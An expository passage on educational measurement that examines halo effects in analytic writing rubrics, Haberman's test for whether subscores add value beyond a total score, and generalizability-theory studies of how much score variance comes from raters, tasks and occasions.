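In Western Australia's school tests, about 87,000 students wrote a story each year, and about 200 trained raters scored the stories on nine criteria, including spelling, vocabulary, text organisation and an overall "on-balance" judgement. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, noticed a problem with the totals, which clustered around 9, 18 and 27. A student gets these totals by scoring 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of students had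 no more than two scores that departed from a uniform pattern.

The same students' results in reading and mathematics had no such peaks, so the state's children did not simply fall into three levels of ability. The clustering also made the scores less useful to teachers. In one large high school, about 40% of students scored within a five-point range on a scale that ran to 60.

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that the on-balance judgement was influencing the other scores. In a trial to test this, 27 raters scored 632 scripts, each marking only one criterion without knowing the other scores. The halo pattern remained, which ruled out one rater's general impression as the main cause.

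They then looked at the wording. At level 2, "form of writing" asked for a beginning and a complication, while "text organisation" asked for two or more connected ideas. A story with a beginning and a complication almost automatically has two connected ideas, so a student who scored 2 on form of writing was likely to score 2 on text organisation. The researchers rewrote the descriptions to remove this overlap and tested them with 20 raters and 300 scripts, but the pattern weakened only modestly.

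The remaining possibility was the rubric's layout. Seven of the nine criteria had eight levels each, and the levels came from general descriptions of how children progress at school. Nobody had shown that raters could distinguish the same number of levels in every aspect of a story. If a criterion has more levels than raters can tell apart, they may repeat the level they gave on other criteria. If it has too few, they can't record all the differences they see.

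A team therefore compared about 100 stories and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish, with seven for vocabulary and three for paragraphing. The peaks had appeared in each of the five years before the change and in none of the three years after it. Internal reliability, a measure of how consistently the criteria rank students, fell only from .96 to .94. Even that drop may not be a loss, since halo inflates this kind of reliability by making the criteria agree with one another.

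The timing is strong evidence that the new rubric removed the peaks, but weaker evidence that raters began to judge each criterion separately. A rater who scored every criterion from one general impression could also have produced the change. On the old rubric, a slightly better impression could move all nine scores from 1 to 2, so the total would jump from 9 to 18. On the new rubric, the vocabulary score might rise at one level of impression and the paragraphing score at another, so the totals would spread out.

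Humphry and Heldsinger have other reasons to think the judgements became more independent, including raters' comments and the patterns of scores across criteria. They also report a separate study in which scores from the new rubric correlated at .92 with a ranking built from judges' choices between pairs of scripts. This correlation supports the total score, but a total can rank students well even if the separate criterion scores add little. The redesign changed the number of levels, but it also changed several criteria and their descriptions, so it can't isolate the effect of the levels.

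Australia based its national writing rubric on the new design, but some of the problem remained. *Review of the NAPLAN writing marking rubrics* (2020) found signs that scores for ideas, audience, text structure and cohesion carried redundant information when one marker gave all four. Spelling and vocabulary scores were also more similar when they came from one marker than from two, which is consistent with illusory halo. The review noted that a reliable assessment needs some similarity across criteria.

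### Which remedy to use

The American and Australian studies seem to disagree about whether it helps to give each criterion to a different rater, partly because they measured different things. In the American study, Lai and colleagues compared correlations between criterion scores, and the average fell from about .67 to .54 when different raters scored the criteria. In the Australian study, Humphry and Heldsinger checked whether a pattern of uniform scores persisted. That pattern could have remained visible even if correlations had fallen by a similar amount. In both studies, most of the similarity between criterion scores remained when different raters scored them.

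The rubrics probably matter too. If two criteria describe nearly the same thing, raters who work separately will still give similar scores. The Australian rubric was known to have this fault. Lai and colleagues' rubric also had the same number of levels for every criterion, the feature that Humphry and Heldsinger blamed. Some of the correlation between different raters' scores in the American study may therefore come from the rubric, or from features that sway every rater, such as an impressive vocabulary. Using separate raters removes only the error that comes from one person giving several scores.

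If that error is the main problem, splitting the criteria among raters should help, but several people then have to read each essay. If the rubric is the problem, rewriting it is a better use of effort, because the work is done once and helps with every later essay. If the qualities themselves overlap, neither remedy will separate them, and it may be more honest to merge the criteria.

A testing programme can find out some of this cheaply by giving a few hundred scripts to raters who each score only one criterion, then comparing the correlations between criteria with those from ordinary scoring. Much lower correlations would suggest illusory halo within raters. If the correlations fell only slightly, real overlap, shared biases and the rubric would remain possible explanations, and the programme could then check the rubric's wording for criteria that imply one another.

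### Spelling, vocabulary and order

A rater can also let one visible feature stand in for qualities that are harder to judge. Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, looked for such features in stories by sixth-graders learning English. Two hundred trainee teachers each scored four stories on nine criteria. The researchers used two experts' scores on all nine criteria to predict the trainees' scores on each criterion. Ideally, only the experts' punctuation score would predict a trainee's punctuation score.

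Vocabulary and spelling each affected seven of the other eight criteria. The trainees' scores for grammatical complexity depended more on the experts' scores for vocabulary (a standardised coefficient of .32) and spelling (.22) than on the experts' scores for complexity (.16, not statistically significant). Yet the trainees' and experts' complexity scores correlated at .50, which would normally look like fair accuracy. The trainees seem to have achieved this partly by noticing vocabulary and spelling, so they would misjudge a child who spells badly but writes complex sentences.

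These figures may overstate the halo somewhat. The experts' scores contain error too, so their vocabulary score could reflect some real grammatical skill that their grammar score missed. Most of the trainees had never assessed English texts, and they gave each story an overall rating before scoring the criteria, which may have encouraged them to score by general impression.

Experiments that change only the spelling avoid the first problem. Jansen and colleagues (2021) had 51 trainee teachers score essays by learners of English and found that added spelling errors lowered the scores on almost every other criterion. In a second experiment, trainees who had read a warning about this bias showed less of it. A warning is much cheaper than extra raters, but Pulakos's results are a reason to check that the warning makes scores more accurate and doesn't just spread them out.

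In the Pearson study, conventions had the weakest link to the common part of the scores. This is compatible with the finding about spelling because the two studies measured different things. Lai and colleagues' model estimated how much each score shared with the others, while Trüb and colleagues estimated how much each feature of the text affected scores that were supposed to ignore it. Beginners' errors can also make a story hard to understand, so a reader may find them harder to ignore.

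The order in which raters score the criteria might also matter, since an early score can influence the next one. Pearson trained its raters to score development first, then organisation, voice and conventions, but afterwards let them use any order and did not record which they used. Organisation had the strongest link to what the scores had in common, which could reflect either its importance or its place in the sequence.

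A small experiment in South Korea controlled the order in which raters scored the criteria. Eleven newly trained raters scored the same 30 English essays three times, seeing one criterion at a time, and could not go back. The criteria appeared in the usual order (content, organisation, vocabulary, language use), in reverse, or at random. Halo seemed slightly weaker with the random order. Both fixed orders put content next to organisation and vocabulary next to language use, so an impression could easily carry over between similar criteria. But the evidence is thin because the main measure was how much the criteria differed in average difficulty. Raters can be harsher on organisation than on content and still fail to notice which essays are better organised.

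### Finding halo in ordinary scores

Most programmes can't afford to have different people score each criterion. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, proposed a way to look for halo in ordinary data, where each rater scores everything. Their method starts from a standard model of how likely a piece of work is to get score $k$ rather than the score just below it:

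$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty of reaching } k \text{ on this criterion} - \text{rater severity}$$

The new model allows for normal raters, whose difficulty term varies by criterion, and halo raters, whose difficulty term is the same on every criterion. If most raters score correctness well below structure because correctness is harder, a rater who gives both the same score on essay after essay is probably a halo rater. The model estimates the probability that each rater is a halo rater. In a simulation, it classified more than 99% of raters correctly.

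Eckes and Jin applied the model to a German exam for international students who want to attend university in Germany. In the first dataset, where 18 raters scored 307 students on three criteria, they found no clear case of halo. In the second, where 12 raters scored 206 students on nine criteria, they found three probable halo raters. Allowing for halo changed the students' ranks by only about one place on average. In a simulation, Jin and Chiu similarly found that ignoring halo distorted estimates of criterion difficulty and rater severity, but not estimates for the people being rated. Illusory halo can therefore seriously distort a profile of strengths and weaknesses while having little effect on a ranking.

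The German results are only mildly reassuring. Raters in the second dataset scored about 30 essays each, and most criteria were similarly difficult, so halo raters were hard to tell from normal ones. The more complex model fitted the data no better than the simple one, which leaves some doubt about the three raters it identified.

Eckes and Jin argue that the method overturns the older view that true and illusory halo are usually impossible to separate outside the laboratory. But it can separate them only for raters who differ from their colleagues. If nearly all the raters gave uniform scores, as many did in Western Australia, the model could estimate that the criteria were equally difficult, and the similarity would be classed as true halo.

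Rating times from onscreen marking may provide further evidence. *Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) includes rating time in this kind of analysis. Speed alone is ambiguous, because an experienced rater may be both quick and accurate, but when a rater gives nine identical scores within seconds of opening an essay, the scores are worth checking.

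## When does a subscore say more than the total?

A subscore is a score for one part of a test or one criterion of a rubric, shown next to the total. It is worth reporting only if it estimates the skill it covers better than the total does. Most subscores that researchers have checked do not meet this standard, usually because they are based on too few questions or overlap too much with the rest of the test.

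A total score can be a better guide to a student's knowledge of science than a science subscore. This is because luck averages out more over the whole test than over ten science questions, and students who do well in other subjects tend to do well in science too.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) illustrates the problem with an imaginary candidate, Mary, who takes a real American test for future primary-school teachers. Her total of 75 is close to the average of 78.6, but she gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4. She needs to know whether she is weak in mathematics or scored low on those 30 questions by chance.

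### Haberman's test

In *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (2008), Shelby Haberman, a statistician at ETS, proposed a way to decide whether a subscore is more informative than the total. The method compares two estimates of Mary's true subscore, the average subscore she would get over many equivalent versions of the test.

The first estimate starts from the average mathematics score and moves towards her mathematics score by a fraction equal to the subscore's reliability, .85. This gives 19.4 + .85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1. The second estimate uses only her total score and gives 19.4 + .31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3. The multiplier .31 depends on the reliabilities and spreads of the scores and on how strongly the subscores correlate.

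Haberman then asks which method has the smaller error across all candidates. The baseline is to guess that everyone has the average score. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of the baseline error that an estimate removes:

$$\text{PRMSE} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the estimate}}{\text{mean squared error of guessing the average}}$$

A PRMSE of 0 means that the estimate is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means that it is perfect. For the estimate from the subscore, the PRMSE equals the subscore's reliability. For the estimate from the total, it is

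$$\text{PRMSE}_{\text{total}} = \rho^2 \times \text{reliability of the total}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total. The total can mislead because it contains measurement error, which lowers its reliability, or because it measures something different from the subscore, which lowers $\rho$. The subscore has added value if its own PRMSE is the larger of the two.

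Suppose a subscore has a reliability of .70 and the total has a reliability of .90.

| Correlation of true subscore and true total | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| .95 | .70 | .95² × .90 = .81 | Total |
| .80 | .70 | .80² × .90 = .58 | Subscore |

The two estimates are equally good at a correlation of about .88. A subscore can easily correlate this highly with the total because the total includes it. For example, if a test has four equally weighted parts whose true scores correlate with one another at .70, each part correlates with the total at .88.

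On Mary's test, the mathematics subscore passes, at .85 against .76 for the total. The other three subscores fail: language arts (.71 against .72), social studies (.67 against .74) and science (.72 against .79). Mary should therefore take her low mathematics score seriously, but her total score is a better guide to her science ability than her science subscore is.

### How often subscores pass

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, applied the test to existing examinations and to simulated data. Sinharay and colleagues summarise the results. Of 25 examinations, 16 had no subscore with added value, although several of them reported subscores anyway. The other nine averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, and even there only some subscores passed. In the simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 questions and a correlation below about .85 with the other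 subscores. That correlation is "disattenuated", or corrected for random error:

$$\text{disattenuated correlation} = \frac{\text{observed correlation}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

A subscore based on many questions can still be less informative than the total. One reading test for fifth-graders had 55 questions on the meaning of words and phrases and 18 on comprehension. The 55-question subscore had a reliability of .85, but the total's PRMSE for it was .87, so the total predicted the true subscore slightly better than the subscore itself did. The observed correlation between the two subscores was only .65, but it rose to about .92 after correction for measurement error.

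Score reports often include subscores based on only a few questions, and Sinharay and colleagues show how badly these can mislead. From the teachers' test they built three roughly equivalent short forms, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored 4 or lower in science, which put them at or below the first quartile. On the other two forms, 34% and 49% of these candidates scored above the first quartile. Another 373 candidates looked weak in mathematics and strong in science on the first form, but on each of the other forms only about half of them did better in science than in mathematics. The science questions were somewhat harder, which explains part of the reversal. Even so, a college that sent all 373 to extra mathematics classes would have relied on a pattern that often didn't recur.

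The science scores on two of these forms correlated at .42, while the science score on one form correlated at .50 with the total score on the other. A candidate's total was therefore a better predictor of their next science score than their previous science score was.

*The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores* (Jiang and Raymond, 2018) similarly reports that studies of exams in actual use consistently find that subscores are seldom worth reporting. The main exceptions are scores for the major sections of admission tests, such as reading and mathematics. Subscores for finer divisions within those sections are often not worth reporting. Reporting too many subscores is especially common on professional licensing tests.

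School averages can have the same problem. Averaging over students removes much of the random error, but if schools that are strong in algebra are also strong in geometry, the two subscore averages will add little information beyond the average total.

### When raters give the scores

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. Sawaki and Sinharay (2013), in *Investigating the Value of Section Scores for the TOEFL iBT® Test*, applied Haberman's test to an examination in academic English in which raters score the speaking and writing sections. These are the results for one of the four versions they analysed:

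| Section | PRMSE from the section score | PRMSE from the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | .84 | .86 |
| Listening | .84 | .90 |
| Speaking | .88 | .62 |
| Writing | .74 | .94 |

The speaking subscore easily met the criterion for adding information beyond the total score, and the writing subscore failed it on all four versions of the test. Both results held when Arabic, Korean and Spanish speakers were analysed separately. Candidates completed six speaking tasks but only two writing tasks, one of which also required reading and listening. Some universities still set a separate minimum score for writing.

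A factor analysis in the same study favoured a model with four distinct skills, including writing. This is consistent with the subscore result, because writing can be a distinct skill even if two tasks measure it too imprecisely for the subscore to improve on the total.

Criteria on an essay rubric are a harder case than whole sections because one rater usually scores all of them after reading a single text. Published studies that apply Haberman's test to such scores are hard to find, but a rough calculation is possible with figures from the Pearson study by Lai and colleagues, which compared raters who scored one criterion with raters who scored all four. The table is based on the average reliability of two raters' combined scores in each arrangement, and on the assumption that scores on every criterion vary equally.

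| Criterion | Different raters: criterion score | Different raters: total | Same raters: criterion score | Same raters: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .68 | .72 | .61 | .92 |
| Organisation | .68 | .81 | .61 | 1.02 |
| Voice | .68 | .81 | .61 | .99 |
| Conventions | .68 | .63 | .61 | .81 |

*PRMSE for each criterion, calculated from the published correlations.*

With different raters, only conventions has added value, and a slightly lower reliability would reverse that result. With the same raters, no criterion comes close to having added value. But the value of 1.02 is impossible, because no estimate can remove more than 100% of the error. The formula assumes that errors on different criteria are unrelated, so it treats any correlation between criterion scores as real overlap. When a rater's halo effect raises those correlations, the formula overestimates how well the total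 predicts each true criterion score.

Sinharay and colleagues advise treating a subscore as having no added value when its PRMSE exceeds 1, which they say typically happens because reliability is low. That advice is sensible for multiple-choice questions, but on an essay rubric it could lead a school to drop a criterion that would be informative if a different person scored it.

Shared error can also make a subscore look better than it is. Suppose one rater scores a student's grammar in three essays and marks it down each time for the same harmless habit of phrasing. The three scores will agree partly because of this shared error, so if the school calculates reliability from their agreement, it will overestimate the subscore's PRMSE. If someone else scores organisation, grammar will also look more distinct from organisation than it is.

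A safer check uses a second essay and a second rater. Attali and Sinharay (2015), in *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks*, used a second essay to compare how well a trait score and the total score on one task predicted the same trait on the other. But a computer program scored both tasks, so a bias that affected both essays in the same way could still make a trait look more stable than it was.

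### Borrowing from the rest of the test

An examiner doesn't have to choose between the subscore and the total. Haberman also proposed a weighted average of the two. For Mary's mathematics it is

$$19.4 + 0.62 \times (12 - 19.4) + 0.11 \times (75 - 78.6) \approx 14.4$$

This is between the two earlier estimates but much closer to the one from her mathematics score, because that subscore is reliable. The weighted average is a special case of the augmented subscore, which Howard Wainer and colleagues introduced in 2000. An augmented subscore uses each of the other subscores separately and gives more weight to those that correlate most strongly with the one it estimates.

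The less reliable subscores gain most from the weighted average. For language arts, the PRMSE is .71 with the subscore, .72 with the total and .80 with the weighted average. For mathematics, it rises only from .85 to .87. The full augmented version gives almost the same figures. Sinharay likewise found that augmented subscores had added value more often than ordinary ones.

A drawback of augmentation is that two students with identical answers in mathematics can receive different mathematics scores because one of them reads better. Sinharay and colleagues suggest explaining this by comparison with car insurance, where premiums depend on more than the driving record because other facts help predict future driving. That may not satisfy a student whose mathematics score dropped because of a poor reading score. Augmentation reduces error on average, but it also makes profiles flatter, which may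 hide real differences among a student's abilities.

On an essay rubric, augmenting a subscore with scores on the other criteria can add to the halo effect if one rater gave all the scores, because they share some of the same errors. The augmentation weights should come from data in which different raters scored different criteria.

### Limits of the test

A subscore passes with a PRMSE of .71 against the total's .70, although the difference is too small to matter. Jiang and Raymond cite earlier criticism that the criterion is too liberal for this reason. The PRMSE values are also estimates from a sample of candidates, and *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that the standard method ignores this uncertainty. Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, shows how to use significance tests instead. But with many thousands of candidates, even a trivial difference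 can be statistically significant, so the size of the difference still matters.

The test can also miss differences that matter for teaching. Jiang and Raymond imagine two subscores that correlate at .90. Half the students then receive extra teaching that raises their second subscore by half a standard deviation. The correlation falls only to .873, so a school using a method based on correlations might still report only the total, and could then fail to notice that the teaching had worked.

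They therefore recommend a second index, which estimates how much of the variation in students' profiles is real. In one example, three mathematics subscores each had a reliability of about .80, but only 57% of the variation in the profiles was real. Across 108 simulated conditions, the average was 63%.

### Feedback without added value

Sinharay and colleagues argue that unreliable subscores will point some students to the right weakness but many others to the wrong one. They are answering a claim many teachers would make, that criterion scores help students find their weaknesses even if they add little statistically.

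Their answer is convincing when a test score decides who takes a remedial course, but less so for comments on a draft. Haberman's criterion concerns a skill that would show up again on another version of the test, whereas a teacher who gives a low score for paragraphing may only mean that this essay needs more paragraphs. The student can check this against the essay, and if the teacher is wrong, the student loses perhaps an hour of revision.

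Still, the claim that such scores help needs evidence, for example that subscores predict something outside the test that the total doesn't. *Criterion‐Related Validity* presents a method for checking this and illustrates it with data from the SAT, an American college admission test. In *Subscores and Validity*, Haberman (2008) shows that the possible gain is limited by the reliability of the part of a subscore that the total can't predict. If that reliability is .10, adding the subscore can raise the explained share of variance in any outcome by at most .10. In 2011, Sinharay and colleagues knew of only one study that linked subscores to an outside measure. It found that subscores on a graduate admission test in psychology were more closely related to the number of courses students had taken in the relevant area than to the number in other areas.

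Even if subscores improve prediction, students may not learn more from them, and Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence on that question either. An experiment could randomly assign students to receive only their total, their total with their own criterion scores, or their total with the typical profile for that total. All would then write a new essay for raters who didn't know which feedback each student had received. If students who saw their own scores improved most on their weakest criteria, the individual scores were useful. If the typical profile helped just as much, the benefit probably came from thinking about the criteria, and the teacher could have handed out a list of them without scoring anything.

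## How much of a score comes from the rater, the task and the occasion?

An examiner usually learns more about a student from a second task than from a second rater. Students who do well on one task often do badly on the next, even in the same subject, and extra raters can't average that out. Trained raters add very little error to scores on short science or mathematics tasks. They add more on writing, but even there the choice of topic and genre seems to affect scores more than the choice of rater.

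### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, divides the variance in scores among its sources. In the simplest design, every person does every task and every rater scores all the work. *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) illustrates this design with a science test that California ran in 1989–90. Students moved between five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. At one they classified leaves, and at another they tested lake water to find out why fish were dying. Three raters gave each student a score from 0 to 4 on every task.

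| Source | What it means | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Some students do better than others across all tasks and raters | .298 | 29% |
| Task | Some tasks are harder for everyone | .092 | 9% |
| Rater | Some raters are more severe with everyone | .003 | 0.3% |
| Person by task | Students rank differently on different tasks | .493 | 48% |
| Person by rater | Raters rank the students differently | .000 | 0% |
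| Task by rater | Some raters are especially severe on particular tasks | .002 | 0.2% |
| Residual | Particular combinations of person, task and rater, plus all other error | .148 | 14% |

The test is meant to measure only the first of these, the variance of the students' universe scores. A student's universe score is the average they would get over every task and rater that the examiner would accept as equally suitable.

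How much of the rest counts as error depends on the decision. If the examiner only wants to rank students who all had the same tasks and raters, a hard task or a severe rater does no harm, because it lowers everyone's score equally. Only the components that involve the person can change the order. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the generalizability coefficient for ranking is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}}$$

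where $p$, $t$ and $r$ stand for person, task and rater. An absolute decision, such as whether a student has reached a fixed standard, also depends on how hard the tasks were and how severe the raters were. The dependability coefficient for such decisions therefore has three more terms in the denominator:

$$\Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_t}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_r}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pt}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{tr}}{n_t n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{ptr}}{n_t n_r}}$$

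With five tasks and three raters, the Californian test has a reliability of .73 for ranking students and .70 for absolute decisions. With ten tasks and one rater, the figures are .82 and .80, even though each student's work needs only ten readings instead of fifteen.

The same components show how far off an individual score can be. With three tasks and one rater, about 95% of students would score within one point of their universe score, a wide margin on a scale from 0 to 4. Twelve tasks would narrow the margin to half a point. Brennan calculates that on an eight-task test with a standard of 2, a student needs an average of 2.6 for the examiner to be 95% confident that a pass is correct.

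### Four raters or four tasks

An examiner can use these formulas to compare designs before paying for any of them. This comparison is called a decision study. Suppose the variance components of an essay examination are .30 for person, .40 for person by task, .03 for person by rater and .26 for the residual. With one task and one rater, the ranking coefficient is .30 / (.30 + .40 + .03 + .26) = .30.

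| Tasks | Raters per task | Readings per student | Ranking coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .30 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | .39 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | .52 |
| 4 | 1, the same for all tasks | 4 | .61 |
| 4 | 1, a different one for each task | 4 | .63 |

Every design except the first needs four readings, so the raters cost about the same. The four-task designs take more of the students' time, which may be why examiners often add a second rater instead. But extra raters can't reduce the .40 for person by task. Even with unlimited raters, one task gives at most .30 / .70 = .43.

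Having a different rater score each task, as in the last row, gives a small improvement without extra scoring, because each rater's taste affects only a quarter of the student's total.

These figures also help explain why the 1966 ETS study that made quick holistic reading respectable succeeded. With the components above, its design of five essays and five readers per essay would give a reliability of .76, while 25 readers of a single essay would give .42.

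Examiners often report only the correlation between two raters who scored the same essay. In the example, that correlation would be about (.30 + .40) / .99 = .71, more than twice the ranking coefficient of .30. It is higher because both raters scored the student on the same topic. If the topic happened to suit the student, both scores rise, and the raters agree on a score that another topic would not have produced. Brennan shows that multiplying the inter-rater correlation (.71) by the reliability that perfect raters would achieve on one task (.43) gives the ranking coefficient for one task and one rater (.30).

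Repeating a single-topic study with new topics doesn't fix its inflated inter-rater correlation. A testing company might report high correlations for twenty essay topics, but if it calculated each one from a single topic, all twenty are too high for the same reason. Brennan (2017) calls this "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*. His remedy is a smaller side study in which the same students write on at least two topics.

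### Science, mathematics and military tasks

*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied this analysis to five data sets, including the Californian test. In the other science study, fifth- and sixth-graders did hands-on investigations, such as finding out which paper towel soaks up the most water. In the mathematics study, sixth-graders explained their reasoning in writing. In the two military studies, retired non-commissioned officers watched Marines and Navy machinists do parts of their jobs and marked each step right or wrong.

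| Tasks | Share of variance from person by task | Ranking coefficient, one task and one rater | Tasks needed for about .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on science | 82% | .15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| Californian science | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | .19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | .12 | 35 |

Apart from the residual, the components that involved raters were zero or negligible in all five. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater may be enough. The mathematics raters used a holistic rubric with six levels, so raters can agree closely on this kind of work without scoring separate criteria. We can't assume the same of long essays, where a rater has much more to judge than in a table of measurements or a step that a Marine either did or didn't perform.

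The numbers of tasks are less precise than they look because they depend on coefficients that, like QWK and the ICC, fall when the people tested are more alike. The choice of task also mattered less in the California science study than in the other one, perhaps because only the California students were told which steps to follow.

Supporters of performance testing objected to these results on the grounds that the researchers had defined the subject too broadly or that the tasks weren't similar enough. Shavelson and colleagues answered that students' results varied even across six versions of nearly the same task, in which they worked out what was inside a sealed box by connecting a circuit to it. This answers the second objection well, but the person-by-task component in this part of the analysis also contained random error, so the true variation was smaller than the estimate.

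School averages still require many tasks. To rank schools on the Californian test with a coefficient of about .80, an examiner could give ten tasks to 25 students in each school or five tasks to 100. Judging a school against a fixed standard would take about fifteen tasks with 50 students or twelve with 100.

### Writing in different genres

Raters matter more in writing. Bouwer, Béguin and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of genre on the generalizability of writing scores*, had 67 Dutch children aged eleven and twelve each write three persuasive letters, three argumentative essays, three adventure stories and three personal stories. Trainee teachers, usually three per text, scored each text as a whole by comparing it with an average example. Earlier studies couldn't separate the effect of genre from the effect of topic because they had used either several genres with one topic in each or several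 topics in one genre.

Stable differences between the children accounted for only 10% of the variance in scores. Another 11% came from some genres getting higher scores than others, and 4% from individual children doing relatively better in some genres. Children doing better on one topic than another within the same genre accounted for 19%. For example, a child might write a good letter to a supermarket and a weak one to a chocolate company, though both letters complained about a promotional campaign. Differences in how severely raters scored accounted for 18%, compared with 0.3% in the Californian science test. The residual was 36%.

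These components give a ranking coefficient of just under .15 when the same rater scores one text from every child. The coefficient falls to about .11 if different raters score different children, because differences in how severely they score then also affect the ranking.

Bouwer and colleagues calculated that a ranking coefficient of .70 requires twelve texts per child, three in each of four genres, with two raters per text, or 24 readings in total. If all 24 readings were of a single text, the coefficient would be only about .29. To reach .70 for absolute judgements, each child would have to write 24 texts in six genres, with three raters per text, and schools are unlikely to collect that many.

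A school needs fewer texts and raters if it only wants to know how well children write one kind of text. Personal stories needed three texts and three raters to reach .70, and each of the other genres needed about five texts and five raters. At school, children of this age often write about their own experiences, so they may have a settled way of doing it, while they have to work out how to write a persuasive letter each time.

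When teachers with at least five years' experience scored the persuasive letters, their scores were hardly better than the trainees' as a guide to how well a child writes. Differences in rater severity fell from 24% of the variance to 18%, but the person-by-task share rose from 23% to 30%.

The study was small and its raters had only brief training, so another school shouldn't expect exactly the same percentages. The general pattern is common, though. Bouwer and colleagues cite a 2009 meta-analysis by Huang in which roughly a quarter of the variance in performance scores came from the interaction between person and task, and another tenth from differences in task difficulty.

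### Doctors and their cases

Medical examiners found the same problem and called it case specificity. In many clinical examinations, students see a series of standardized patients, people trained to present an illness the same way to every student. *Use of Standardized Patients in Clinical Assessments* (Vu and Barrows, 1994) reviewed large examinations of this kind and found generalizability coefficients from .41 to .85, mostly around .50 to .60.

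A student's performance varied from case to case even within one specialty. It also varied when two patients had the same diagnosis but different complaints, or the same complaint but different diagnoses. A student who handles one patient with chest pain well may therefore miss something important in the next.

Raters with training and detailed checklists agreed fairly well, with intraclass correlations of .68 to .79. Vu and Barrows report that van der Vleuten and Swanson recommended in 1990 that an examination with few raters should use more cases and put fewer raters on each. With twenty doctors, for example, twenty stations with one doctor each will generally be better than ten stations with two.

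Tutorials give similar results. *Multiple tutorial-based assessments* analysed the marks of nearly 400 medical students over eight teaching units. In the first year, differences between students accounted for 10% of the variance and case specificity for 36%. In the second year the figures were 8% and 28%.

### Good and bad attempts

Most tests give each task only once. If a student does badly on the paper-towel investigation, the examiner can't tell whether the student is weak at that kind of investigation or would have done it well the following week. The person-by-task component in an ordinary study includes variation from both causes.

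Shavelson and colleagues could separate the effects of task and occasion for 26 students who did two of the science tasks in May and again in October. Stable differences in how students ranked on the two tasks accounted for 32% of the variance in scores. Another 59% came from the person-by-task-by-occasion interaction, meaning that some students did better on the paper towels task in May and on the other task in October, while others did the reverse. The person-by-occasion component was zero, so students didn't seem to have good or bad days that affected both tasks. Overall differences between students accounted for only 4%.

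In 1997, Cronbach and three colleagues, including Brennan, objected that what researchers had been calling task variance might be largely variance between attempts. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* describes a reanalysis in which the original researchers found support for the objection and concluded that variance between tasks and variance between attempts were both large.

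The distinction affects which remedy will work. If students are better at some kinds of task than others, an examiner can group similar tasks and draw some from each group, which should reduce error without making the test longer. Grouping won't reduce the error that comes from the same student doing the same task differently from one attempt to the next.

Adding tasks reduces both the error from the choice of task and the error from variation between attempts at the same task. In the data from the 26 students, the variance was .63 for person by task and 1.16 for person by task by occasion. If the small rater components are ignored, giving one task twice leaves an error variance of .63 + 1.16/2 = 1.21, while giving two different tasks once each leaves (.63 + 1.16)/2 = .90. Repeating the same task is worse because it averages out only the variation between attempts.

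These estimates are uncertain because they come from only 26 students and two tasks, and most of the students scored high. Some students may also have learned or forgotten more than others in the five months between attempts, and the analysis counts that real change in ability as error. In *The Dependability and Interchangeability of Assessment Methods in Science*, Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue (2000) left only about a month between two attempts at tests on electric circuits, and they also found that scores were less dependable once they counted occasion as a source of error. A coefficient from a single sitting is therefore probably too high, even if the test has many tasks.

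When students perform differently from one attempt to the next, two test formats can also seem to measure different abilities. In 1993, Shavelson and colleagues concluded that only students' notebooks could substitute for watching them do an experiment. After the reanalysis, they found that computer simulations were just as good a substitute. Variation in students' performance across tasks and occasions limited both methods.

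### What a better rubric can improve

A clearer rubric can reduce differences in raters' severity, their disagreements about which students are better, and some of the residual error. In the essay example, if a rubric removed all of the person-by-rater and residual error, one task would give a coefficient of .43. Keeping the ordinary rubric and one rater but adding a second task would give .45.

Rubrics still matter. With four tasks, the perfect rubric would raise the coefficient from .61 to .75, and the gain would be even larger for absolute decisions where raters differ in severity as much as the Dutch trainees did. But a real rubric brings a much smaller gain, and the studies that compared analytic and holistic scoring directly found only slight differences in agreement. Adding another task would probably improve reliability more than choosing between the two.

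Generalizability studies that use both kinds of rubric on the same work seem to be rare. The science study by Klein and colleagues comes close. The formulas help explain why analytic scoring lost its advantage in that study when scores covered a whole task. Disagreement between raters matters little when it is a small part of the error, and more questions reduce it further.

The benchmark texts that Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023) tested reduced task-specific variance as well as rater variance. A scoring method can't change how well a child writes on each topic, so some of what looks like person-by-task variance must come from the scoring, perhaps because raters apply different standards to different topics. Better scoring may therefore reduce some of the task variance, at least when the texts belong to the same genre.

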